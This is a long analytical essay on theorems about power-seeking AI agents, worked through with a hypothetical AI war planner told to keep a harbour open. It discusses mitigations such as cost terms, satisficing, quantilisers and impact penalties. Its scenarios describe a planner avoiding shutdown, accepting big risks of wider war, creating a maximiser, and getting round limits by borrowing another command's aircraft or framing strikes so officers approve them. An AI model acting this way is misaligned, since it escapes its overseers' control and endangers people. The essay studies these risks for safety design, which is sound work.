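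They illustrate the result with a toy universe in which each region is a string of ones and zeros. The agent wants ones in the regions it values, and it can burn a digit in one place for the energy to change a digit somewhere else. It burns nearly everything in a region it is indifferent to. In a region it values, it turns as many digits as it can into ones and burns what it can't use. In either case, anyone living there who wanted a different arrangement of digits would be unlikely to get it.

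Of the theorems, this one comes closest to describing a planner with a known aim, because it doesn't count goals. It shows precisely how the omission premise and the usefulness premise work together. But war seldom offers a cheap lunch, since landing craft sink and retreating troops burn fuel. The model also assumes that what happens in a region depends only on what the agent does there. In the model, a raid on the mainland therefore can't cause the neighbour to mine the channel, although regions can still affect each other through the agent's stock of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can cover other agents only if the planner already has some way to predict what they will do.

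### Goals that fit the training

A developer may know what the planner's training rewarded without knowing what goal the planner learned. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both qualify. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

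Suppose a trained agent arrives in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Let n be the number of states it could keep revisiting often enough for the repeated rewards to outweigh a single visit. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, among the goals that fit the training and favour one choice over the other, at least n/(n + 1) favour avoiding shutdown. If n is 9, that is at least 90 percent.

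If missile attacks were the only thing that closed the harbour in training exercises, a war planner might have learned to stop missiles rather than to keep the harbour open. In a real war, it might then bomb batteries that no longer threatened any ships. But the theorem needs strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. For instance, they assume that training picks a goal at random from those that fit the agent's behaviour in training, and that the new situation leads to no state the agent met there. Their proof also swaps the rewards of states that training never reached. If the exercises had included the shutdown state, the proof would fail, because swapping that state's reward could contradict what the agent did in training.

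### Power as a set of lotteries

In all the results of Turner, Krakovna and their colleagues, the agent adds up rewards step by step. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney lets the agent value final outcomes in any way, as long as it maximises expected utility. He defines a lottery as a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about. With escorts alone, for example, the harbour planner might be able to give the harbour any chance of staying open up to 85 percent. If it also has minesweepers, which it is free to leave in port, it can choose any of those chances or 90 percent.

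His Proposition 1 covers a choice like this, between a position that offers certain lotteries and one that offers all of those and more. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries, but it isn't certain to, because it may have no use for the extra ones. Proposition 2 covers a larger increase in power, in which the new set of lotteries extends the old one in every direction. Whatever lottery the agent would have picked before, it can now shift some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. An agent with random goals is then practically certain to choose the larger set, and it will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

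Tarsney thinks these propositions support some of the traditional examples of instrumental convergence. A destroyed agent can bring about only the lottery that follows from doing nothing, and a surviving agent could usually do nothing too. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, because the agent can ignore it. But he accepts that real choices seldom meet the propositions' conditions, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. If the planner bombs the neighbour's headquarters, it may then be able to make a quick victory more likely, but it can no longer choose a strategy that ends in a truce signed there. The two propositions do not apply, because neither bombing the headquarters nor sparing it leaves the planner with every option that the other would.

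One might hope for a better measure of power that could rank any two positions. According to Proposition 5, no complete ranking can predict which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. In the proof, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the rest equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Tarsney distinguishes an "easy to please" agent, which finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, from a "hard to please" agent, which finds most of them nearly as bad as possible. With ten outcomes, and taking both agents to the extreme, their expected utilities are:

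| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers to rule out its one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers to make its one good outcome more likely. So we have to know something about an agent's goals before we can say which choice gives it more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour. Similarly, a government that can live with almost any settlement short of nuclear war will want the power to block a few outcomes, while one that will accept only a particular border will want the power to impose that border.

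The two agents agree again about absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because each could use it to get its favourite. Since small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects most maximisers to want it unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. If future AI agents live among many rivals and none can hope for anything close to absolute power, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

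### Objections to the theorems

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that they would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their present desires. As Thorstad explains, Gallow finds that they may also favour preserving their options, but he doubts that this would lead them to disempower humans. Disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that tends to preserve its options also need not try to make them as secure as possible. In war, a dislike of chance could favour or discourage an attack. A neighbour's launcher is more predictable once it is wrecked, but the neighbour's response to the attack may be harder to predict than a working launcher.

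Gallow also objects, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then power is useful by definition and proving so is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his own definitions are different and that even his simplest results have consequences, for example that agents may make sacrifices and take risks to become more powerful.

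Thorstad accepts the formal results of Turner and colleagues but raises three objections to what people conclude from them, one of which he calls premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe requires that AI agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity, but Turner and colleagues show at most that agents would avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown makes a dangerous agent harder to stop but doesn't make an agent dangerous. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

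Benson-Tilsen and Soares fill part of this gap with a model in which the agent takes resources from others when it has no reason to care about them. Thorstad criticises their model too, in a longer version of his paper. Avoiding shutdown would also be dangerous by itself in a war planner, because an armed system that keeps fighting after its government has called off the war can do serious harm without seeking world domination.

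In Thorstad's Dreamland example, designers replace the off state with a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the left-hand or right-hand room. By the theorem about keeping options open, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. If Turner and colleagues accept this, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much alike. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but he points out that we then learn little about shutdown from counting states either.

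A defender of the theorems could reply by counting only differences that a goal might plausibly be about. Few goals distinguish the fourth sheep from the fifth, but many distinguish an open harbour from a closed one, and an agent in Dreamland can no longer affect whether the harbour is open. This reply preserves a version of the claim, but it requires an assumption about the agent's goals. When the aim is known, the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter. If the harbour planner would lose two open days if officers took over, it would lose two open days by entering Dreamland, whether Dreamland had one state or a million.

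Thorstad's most damaging objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so how it would behave if its rewards were reassigned tells us little about what it will do. He imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped he would rob her, but he doesn't think he could easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more reassignments that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

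Krakovna and Kramar offer a partial answer, because they shuffle only the rewards that training has left open. Agents with quite different goals could behave identically in every training exercise, so good behaviour there would not show which goal an agent had. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of these goals at random, and Thorstad's objection applies to that assumption too. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but that depends on which mistakes designers make, and the theorems don't cover those mistakes.

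### Why a known war aim needs its own calculation

None of these proofs is about war, so applying them to a war planner is an inference. They mostly concern unknown goals, and the harbour planner's goal is known. Turner and colleagues say their theorems also cover known reward functions. But in that case the theorems describe what happens under most reassignments of the function's rewards, and the planner acts on only one assignment.

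Suppose, with invented numbers, that on day 20 the harbour planner can either continue with escorts or land troops on the mainland. Escorts lead to 51 open days in total. Landing leaves three ways to continue, which lead to 48, 44 and 30 open days. Because landing keeps more options open, it is the better choice in 18 of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four endings. In those 18, one of its three endings gets the 51. Under the planner's actual aim, the escort plan gets the 51, so the planner sends escorts. The 18 assignments that favour landing represent planners with different aims.

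Many reassignments also describe aims that no government would have. For instance, swapping the values of an open and a closed harbour gives a planner that scores a point for each day on which no ship gets into its own side's harbour.

So the theorems neither establish nor refute the usefulness premise for a particular war aim. If the best plan that began with the landing had led to 55 open days, a maximiser would have landed, and the count would still have been 18 cases out of 24. Only a direct comparison of the best plans would show whether it will land.

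The harbour mission also fits poorly with the results that assume repeated rewards or an unlimited future. Day 21 comes only once, and nothing after day 60 affects the planner's score, so there is no high-scoring state to keep returning to. The theorem about keeping options open still applies to short missions, but only as a count of the possible aims that favour doing so.

### When new orders make options valuable

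A commander may not know what next month's war aim will be. A planner whose aim is fixed has a reason to prevent a change of orders, while one that tries to serve whatever orders it eventually gets has a reason to prepare for several possibilities. Tarsney doesn't cover changing aims, because his agents are certain that their utilities will never change.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a game in which a human tells an AI its objective only after the AI has started to act. The best the AI can do is to maximise its expected performance over the objectives that the human might plausibly choose. For a war planner, these might be to keep the harbour open, evacuate the islanders or uphold a truce. Suppose that three opening moves would score as follows, out of 100, depending on the orders that arrive on day 20:

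| Opening move | Keep the harbour open | Evacuate the islanders | Uphold a truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit every ship to the harbour | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Hold some ships in reserve | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Seize a mainland airfield | 90 | 95 | 10 |

If the planner is sure that it will have to keep the harbour open throughout, it commits every ship. If it gives that order a 60 percent chance and each of the others 20 percent, the average scores are 78 for committing every ship, 89 for holding some in reserve and 75 for the airfield. So it holds some ships back, even though this is not the best preparation for the order it thinks most likely. Because the planner is uncertain about its objective here, the general idea behind the theorems, that options are valuable to an agent with an unknown goal, applies to it.

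Keeping options open can favour a modest reserve over more territory, as it does here, because taking the airfield would ruin the chance of a truce. But if the staff forget to list a truce among the possible orders and give evacuation the whole remaining 40 percent, the averages become 72 for committing every ship, 89 for the reserve and 92 for the airfield. The planner then invades the mainland to be ready for an evacuation that may never happen. The omission premise therefore matters for future orders as well as for the present aim.

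Turner also proposes a way to discourage an agent from gathering options it doesn't need. In his method, attainable utility preservation, the agent gets a reward for its task and a penalty for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. In simple grid worlds, this produced cautious but still effective behaviour, even when the other tasks were random. A war planner trained this way would get a penalty for exhausting its escorts, because it could then do less, and for seizing an airfield, because it could then do more. These experiments don't show that the method would work in a war, where the enemy also changes what the planner can do.

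### When decisive superiority is within reach

The theorems also become more informative if one side can impose almost any outcome it likes. Suppose the harbour planner could disarm the neighbour, hold the coast and keep every other country out of the war, all with little loss. It could then keep the harbour open, evacuate the islanders or dictate a truce, and an outsider who knew nothing about its orders could reasonably guess that it would take those steps. Such superiority over a whole theatre is rare in wars between states, but a small conflict with a weak opponent and no outside allies might come close.

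Even then, the planner's aim determines how much the opportunity is worth. Suppose that a successful attempt to gain complete control would keep the harbour open for all 60 days, while a failed attempt would leave it open for 20. If s is the chance of success, the attempt beats the escort plan's 51 days only when:

60 × s + 20 × (1 − s) > 51

The chance of success must be above 77.5 percent because the planner already expects to do well without complete control. If the best alternative kept the harbour open for only 30 days, a chance above 25 percent would be enough. These figures leave out the risk of a wider war, so a planner using them would accept worse odds than its commander would.

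Superiority can also make negotiation less attractive. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade and cooperate only while they gain more from it than from taking what they want. A neighbour with working batteries can offer the planner a valuable promise not to fire them. Once the planner can destroy all the batteries with little effort or loss, that promise is worth much less to it, unless its objective also gives some value to the neighbour's safety.

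## Does limiting the war aim remove the incentive to go further?

The harbour mission is about as limited as a war aim can be. It covers one port for 60 days and demands no territory, money or change of government from the neighbour. A simple version of the case shows why a planner might still use large-scale means to achieve it.

### The harbour calculation

Suppose the mission succeeds only if the harbour stays open for the whole 60 days, and the planner maximises the chance of that. Each intact battery adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the harbour closes on any given day. (These figures are invented, like the others for the harbour.) With ten intact batteries, the daily chance of closure is 1 percent, so the chance of success is:

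0.99^60 = 54.7%

If the planner destroys all ten on the first day, missiles can no longer close the harbour. But the raid might start a wider war that closes the harbour at once. If the risk of such a war is r, the chance of success is 1 − r, and the planner strikes whenever r is below 45.3 percent. Hardly any government would accept a 40 percent risk of a wider war to keep one port open for two months. The planner would accept that risk because a wider war lowers its score only by closing the harbour.

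The length of the mission makes a large difference:

| Length of mission | Chance of success without a strike | Planner strikes if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| 20 days | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| 60 days | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| 365 days | 2.6% | 97.4% |

Over five days, the batteries have little time to do harm, so even a small risk of a wider war outweighs the benefit of destroying them. Over a year, the harbour will almost certainly close at some point, so the planner will try nearly anything to keep it open. If the government gives no end date, a planner that looks far enough ahead will accept any risk of a wider war short of certainty.

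If r is 10 percent, a government could keep the planner from ever striking by giving it a five-day mission and renewing it. But over twelve such missions, the harbour would have only a 54.7 percent chance of staying open throughout, compared with 90 percent if the planner had struck on the first day.

A planner that intends to strike also has a reason to strike immediately. Suppose that r is 10 percent and diplomats ask for ten days to arrange a truce that would end the danger. Striking now gives a 90 percent chance of success. If the planner waits, the harbour has a 90.4 percent chance of surviving the ten days, and the planner can still strike if the talks fail. On these figures, waiting is better only if the chance of a truce is above 95 percent. A truce would let the planner avoid a 10 percent risk of failure, but the lives it would also save are not part of the planner's score.

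Now suppose that the objective does count a wider war, as a loss c times as large as the value of success. The planner strikes only if:

(1 − r) − c × r > 0.547, or r < 0.453/(1 + c)

At c = 10 the limit on r falls from 45.3 to 4.1 percent, and at c = 100 it falls to 0.45 percent. A raid with a 3 percent risk of a wider war is therefore acceptable to a government that puts c at 10, but not to one that puts it at 100, even though both have the same aim of one harbour for 60 days. So limiting the aim does not by itself hold this planner back, unless the limit is a very short deadline, but including the cost of a wider war in its objective does.

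The calculation assumes that the war can't widen unless the planner strikes. If a missile hitting the docks could bring in an ally, leaving the batteries alone would also risk widening the war, and even a careful government would have more reason to strike.

### A standard to meet instead of a chance to maximise

The commander could ask for a good enough chance of success instead of the best one. Ignoring the risk of a wider war for a moment, these are the smallest raids that would meet various standards:

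| Required chance of success | Batteries to destroy | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 54.7% |
| 70% | 5 | 74.0% |
| 80% | 7 | 83.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 94.2% |
| 95% | 10 | 100% |

A modest standard allows the planner to leave half the batteries alone but doesn't require it to. Destroying all ten also meets a 70 percent standard, and nothing in the standard favours the smaller raid.

Including r again can even lead a planner with a standard to destroy more. Suppose any raid, large or small, carries a 10 percent risk of a wider war. Destroying five batteries then gives a 66.6 percent chance of success, below the 70 percent standard. The planner has to destroy a sixth battery to meet the standard, which raises the chance to 70.8 percent.

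A maximiser has no such stopping point. The harbour aim limits what counts as success, but not how much the planner will do to make success slightly more likely. Bostrom's paperclip agent kept recounting its 32 paperclips for this reason. Turner repeats an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which a machine that has to prove one mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing resources to raise its chance of finding the proof.

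In the harbour case, suppose the planner has destroyed all ten batteries, and its staff think there is a 1 percent chance that an eleventh is hidden in a forest. If it exists, the eleventh battery would have about a 5.8 percent chance of closing the harbour over the 60 days, so bombing the forest would improve the chance of success by only about 0.06 percentage points. A maximiser with idle aircraft would still bomb the forest if doing so raised the risk of a wider war by less than that. It might then target a factory that could build a twelfth battery.

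Each further attack adds less certainty than the last, and the paperclip agent's gains shrank in the same way. A small fixed penalty for each further attack would therefore stop the planner fairly early, as would requiring only 95 percent certainty that the aim has been met. The search for certainty is a real problem for a bounded aim, but one of the easier ones to fix.

### Explicit cost terms

The most direct fix is to add the missing harms to the objective, each with a penalty. The staff then have to list the harms, decide how large each penalty should be, and forecast how likely each plan is to cause each harm.

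The worst harms are especially hard to forecast precisely enough. At c = 100, the planner strikes if it estimates the risk of a wider war at 0.3 percent and holds back if it estimates 1 percent. Such wars are too rare and too different from one another for anyone to measure the risk that finely. Setting c correctly matters as much. If the staff enter 10 when the government's real figure is 100, the planner will launch every raid with a risk between 0.45 and 4.1 percent, all of which the government would have refused.

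Listing the side effects to avoid is harder still. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, point out that each action can have many effects and that explicitly penalising all the bad ones is impractical. The harbour staff might remember the wider war and the villages near the batteries, but forget the pipeline under the strait or the prisoners whom the neighbour holds. Some language models might fill in some of these gaps.

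*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a theorem about agents that maximise a proxy, an incomplete written stand-in for what people want. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. Without that much information, the agent does worse than if it followed a policy chosen with no information about the goal. The theorem is a formal version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

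But the paper also proves that a modest proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result called "Goldilocks' law". A few sensible cost terms may well be enough for a program that only has to rank a dozen plans written by officers. They are less likely to be enough for software that searches millions of plans, because a wider search has more chances to find one that does terrible harm in a way the terms don't cover. Cost terms that worked for one planner may therefore fail for a more capable one.

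Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar effect in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, no matter how the designers distribute the rewards for items such as keys and swords. A better algorithm leaves whenever the rewards make leaving worthwhile. DQN stays only because it can't find the exit, and a harbour planner could likewise look moderate because it is bad at finding raids.

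### Satisficing

A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, takes the first plan that scores above a threshold. A threshold is much easier to write than a list of penalties. The designer doesn't have to know much about war, but does have to know which plans the planner will consider first. If the first plan is to destroy all ten batteries, the satisficer accepts it and never considers the escorts.

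Choosing at random among the plans that pass is not much better. If 10 escort plans pass, along with 200 versions of a raid that differ in route and timing, a random choice produces a raid 95 percent of the time. Turner and Tadepalli's results use the same kind of counting, and they include satisficing among the decision rules that tend towards power. In their simplest example, Pac-Man dies in one of three possible outcomes, so he survives two times in three even if he ignores his goal and picks an outcome at random.

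A satisficer might also meet its threshold by creating a maximiser. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI safety research institute MIRI, notes that maximising can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. A harbour planner with a 90 percent standard could hand the campaign to another command's targeting software, which scores a point for every launcher it destroys. This would meet the planner's standard, but the software would continue until no launchers were left.

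Some of these problems go away if the planner has something else to optimise once a plan is good enough. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), which is about how software agents can answer for their conduct, observes that an agent may have to satisfice on one dimension while optimising another. People who judge its performance afterwards need to know which is which. The same is true for people who give it orders. Suppose that each battery the planner destroys adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a wider war:

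| Order to the planner | Batteries destroyed | Risk of a wider war | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 70% chance of success, then the least risk of a wider war | 5 | 5% | 70.3% |
| At most an 8% risk of a wider war, then the best chance of success | 8 | 8% | 81.6% |
| The best chance of success | 10 | 10% | 90.0% |

The first order gives the planner a reason to leave batteries alone, but under the second it treats the 8 percent as an allowance and uses all of it.

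*Designing for Accountable Agents* adds that thresholds may have to change with circumstances. If the standard is a 70 percent chance of keeping the harbour open for the rest of the mission, the planner has to order a raid on the first day. With 30 days left, it meets the standard without one, because the harbour has a 74 percent chance of staying open with all ten batteries intact. A commander who raised the standard after every near miss would give the planner a new reason to strike.

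Limiting the search also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers satisficers and a related design, quantilisers, and expects that neither would be worth the lost performance, because they restrict all of an agent's planning. In war, weaker performance might be easier to accept, since the limit would exclude some of the plans that the commander would most regret. But a government that fears losing would be tempted to raise the threshold.

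The DeepMind paper is more hopeful about rewarding each of an agent's steps based on an overseer's approval instead of the eventual outcome. It cites experiments in which this stopped language models from using early steps to set up undeserved rewards later. A harbour planner trained this way would gain nothing by moving aircraft forward on day 3 to make a raid on day 10 hard to refuse, unless the overseer approved of the move itself. But the overseer would have to understand the purpose of each step, and an officer can approve a series of reasonable steps that leads to an outcome he would never have agreed to. The paper also warns that a naive version of the method could leave agents unable to plan far ahead, which would be a serious fault in a campaign planner.

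### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed quantilisers in a 2016 paper as a more careful form of satisficing. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, for example the plans that experienced officers would write, weighted by how likely they are to write them. It ranks these plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth. At q = 1 it imitates the officers, and as q approaches zero it approaches always choosing the plan with the highest expected utility among those the officers might write.

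Suppose officers planning for the harbour are equally likely to write any of 1,000 plans. Two of these plans include a disaster that the objective doesn't count, and both score in the top ten. The officers would pick one of the two 0.2 percent of the time. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it would pick one of them 2 percent of the time. With q = 0.01 it picks from the top ten, which raises the chance to 20 percent. A maximiser would always pick a disastrous plan if one of the two has the highest score.

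The general rule is that a quantiliser never chooses a plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. It follows that:

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution

Nobody has to list the hidden harms for this to hold, so quantilisation is the most direct answer to the omission premise. The designer only has to trust that the officers' own plans are reasonably safe on average. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gives the intuition for this kind of assumption with the example of a teacher who writes a reward function. The teacher may forget some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

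Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses the rule to work out how well a quantiliser is guaranteed to perform. If the officers' plans have an average hidden cost of k, the guarantee is the average score of the top fraction minus k/q. With invented harbour figures, and k worth 1 percentage point of success:

| Fraction q | Average chance of success | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
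|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the officers) | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 2 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 10 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 100 | −20 |

Choosing among the better half of the plans gives the best guarantee. Being more selective adds a few points of success but multiplies the harm that might be hidden in the choice. If the officers' plans had all scored about the same, imitating the officers would have been best.

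The guarantee also holds only if a plan's hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. Suppose some of the officers' plans would prevent a great war and others would start one. Their effects could cancel out on average, so the officers' plans would look safe. But if the plans that start a war scored higher, the quantiliser would keep those and discard the ones that prevent it. Carey shows that without a limit on hidden benefits, only imitation has any guarantee. It is hard to be confident about such a limit in war, where a raid on one neighbour may deter another or provoke it.

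Carey also tested the method on three games with misleading scores, using recordings of human players as the base. In one, the program had to move a hopping figure forward but scored points for leaning forward, and an ordinary maximiser learned to lean until the figure fell over. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only at q = 0.01. In the pinball game, the only one in which the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The test covered only three games, with five training runs for each method, so it is weak evidence for the method and doesn't show how it would work in war.

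Another problem is that bombing an enemy's missile batteries is a normal plan for officers to propose in a war. If a third of the officers' plans involve a raid, and raids give the best chance of an open harbour, the top tenth will consist entirely of raids. MIRI hopes that a quantiliser will avoid strategies that are bizarre by the standards of the base distribution, such as seizing control of resources. That would probably prevent an unheard-of attack on a neutral country's satellites, but it wouldn't prevent an ordinary escalation. Even where the bound holds, it can be too loose. If the officers' own plans carry an average risk of a wider war of 0.5 percent, the bound at q = 0.1 is 5 percent, far above the 0.45 percent that a government with c = 100 would accept.

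MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Suppose it takes three reckless decisions on three successive days to start a wider war, and an officer makes a reckless decision on 1 percent of days. If the days are independent, the officer starts the war one time in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh each day may be reckless on up to 10 percent of days, and so start the war up to one time in a thousand. The planner can limit this increase in risk from a thousandfold to tenfold by choosing a complete 60-day plan at the start, including its responses to whatever the neighbour does. But it then needs a base distribution of complete plans, and there are few real campaigns to build one from.

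### Impact penalties

Another approach is to penalise the planner for changing the world more than its task requires. Attainable utility preservation, Turner's penalty on changes in what else an agent could do, is one example. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the formula. If R is the reward for the real task and Q_i is how well the agent could do on another, auxiliary goal i, the agent maximises:

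R − λ × Σ|Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)| / Σ Q_i(doing nothing)

The designer chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty. The harbour planner might have three auxiliary tasks, with these scores out of 100:

| Auxiliary task | If it leaves the batteries alone | If it destroys them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the islanders | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Search for survivors at sea | 50 | 30 | 20 |
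| Escort a convoy elsewhere | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The changes add up to 60 and the scores for doing nothing add up to 150, so the penalty is 0.4 × λ. Destroying the batteries raises the chance of success by 0.453, if we ignore r. The planner therefore destroys them if λ is below about 1.1 and leaves them alone if λ is higher. The formula also penalises the improvement in evacuation, because an agent free to increase its abilities could do so by avoiding shutdown.

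Turner and his co-authors tested the method on five small grids. The agent had to reach a goal without, for example, wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its own off switch. The full version passed all five tests, and a version that learned by trial and error behaved well on most of them with only five random auxiliary goals. The later paper by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended the method to a much more complex simulated world, where a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

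So the designer doesn't need a list of harms, but does need to define "doing nothing", and the grid experiments show how much can go wrong with that definition. In one test, a vase on a conveyor belt was about to fall off the end and break. Some versions of the agent compared the world with what would have happened if they had never acted. They rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break so that the world would match that comparison. A harbour planner built like this might clear the mines from a channel, collect its reward and lay them again. Another version compared the world with its starting state, and it interfered with a change that was already under way. In a war, that comparison would penalise the planner for letting a peace settlement go ahead, because peace differs from the situation on day 1.

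Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. This fixed both problems on the grids when the planner looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. Versions that looked only one step ahead missed later effects and disabled the off switch. If a raid causes the neighbour's ally to mobilise three weeks later, the planner has to predict the mobilisation before it can penalise it. Nobody can perfectly predict what an ally's cabinet will do, so an impact penalty depends on much the same forecasts as an explicit penalty for a wider war.

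How change is measured also matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) criticises a simple measure based only on whether the agent could still restore the earlier state of the world. This measure gives every irreversible change the same penalty, whatever its size. Since nearly every military plan causes some irreversible damage, a planner with this measure would incur the full penalty for the first house it destroyed and no further penalty for destroying a thousand more. The paper's own measure and Turner's both avoid this problem, though the paper does not claim to have found every bad incentive.

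Attainable utility preservation measures changes in what the planner could still do, so it may miss harm to other people, which is a particular problem in war. If a raid kills the inhabitants of a village next to a battery, the planner may be just as able as before to evacuate the islanders, search the sea and escort convoys, in which case the penalty is zero. The designer can add a relevant auxiliary task, such as delivering food to that village, but only if they think of the village beforehand.

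### The two premises as design choices

The maximising and omission premises describe how the software is built, so a buyer can refuse both. The maximising premise is easier to remove, because developers can readily add a threshold to a program that ranks plans by score. A threshold makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Removing the omission premise would be enough, since the best plan by a complete objective is the one the commander wants, but nobody can write a complete objective for a war. Developers can realistically hope to make the omissions smaller and have the planner search less aggressively where they remain.

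Combining a threshold with a second criterion makes good use of both repairs. When the commander asked for a 70 percent chance of success and then the least risk of a wider war, the planner destroyed five batteries, and nobody had to decide how many open harbours a wider war is worth. The planner only had to rank the plans by risk, which is easier than estimating a risk to within a fraction of a percent. The choice of threshold still trades success against the risk of a wider war. At 60 percent, the planner would have destroyed two batteries with a 2 percent risk of a wider war, so by asking for 70 percent the commander accepted 3 more points of risk, perhaps without noticing. The planner also ignores any harm that neither criterion covers. If two plans for hitting five batteries carried the same risk of a wider war, it would have no reason to avoid the one that involved a strike next to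 a school.

All of this assumes that the planner pursues the objective it was given. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers too readily assume this of trained systems. Training always leaves some error, so the system may learn a different goal even if the written one is perfect. The paper concludes that there should be a limit on how hard general-purpose AI optimises. A planner trained to respect a 70 percent standard might have learned a similar standard that leads to different choices in a real war. A government that relies on a threshold would do better to put it in the program that scores the plans, where officers can read and test it, than in the training of the model that writes them.

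## Do limits on forces, authority and rules of engagement stop a planner from going further?

A government that can't write a complete objective for a war can still limit what the planner may do. If the harbour planner has no aircraft and can't get any, the reach premise is false for bombing, even if bombing would keep the harbour open for more days. Armed forces already limit their human commanders in this way.

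### How doctrine limits a plan

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) makes the higher commander's intent a reference point for the whole plan. A commander's intent is a short written statement of what the force must accomplish and why. It should also state which risks the commander will and won't accept. For the harbour, the commander might write that the port matters because of the alliance with the island, and that keeping it open is not worth a wider war. This would give the planner some of the information that an objective of 60 open days leaves out.

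The staff then list the limits on the commander's freedom of action. A constraint is something he must do, such as keeping one berth free for hospital ships, and a restraint is something he must not do, such as sending troops onto the mainland. The US joint planning manual's definition of these limits, which the online dictionary Multitran reproduces, also covers diplomatic agreements, rules of engagement, and political and economic conditions in the countries affected.

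Rules of engagement are directives on when, how and how far a force may use violence or do anything that might look provocative. They can change during planning. NATO staffs send provisional requests for rules of engagement while they are still analysing the mission, and a finished plan normally includes a formal request. A planner that recommends asking for wider authority is therefore doing what any staff is expected to do under doctrine.

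NATO also tells the staff to recommend the plan most likely to succeed among those that fit the commander's attitude to risk and keep human and material losses and financial costs acceptable. This is close to maximising the probability of success within limits. Because that probability doesn't measure everything the commander cares about, the approach works well if the limits cover the rest.

### Three ways to enforce a limit

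The same restraint, such as a ban on striking the mainland, can be strong or weak depending on what holds it in place.

| Enforcement | In the harbour case | How a plan might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner lacks access to the means | Its software cannot send orders to strike aircraft | It asks another command or an ally to bomb the batteries |
| A human must approve | An officer signs every strike order | It presents the strike in a way that makes approval likely |
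| The limit is only in its instructions | Its orders say "do not strike the mainland" | It finds a loophole, or its training did not make it follow the order reliably |

Lack of access is the strongest of the three limits because it works whatever the planner's goal. A program that only ranks plans controls no aircraft that could be withheld, but the staff can get a similar effect by deleting every plan that includes a mainland strike before the program scores the rest. Withholding access fails if the planner can borrow what it lacks from another command.

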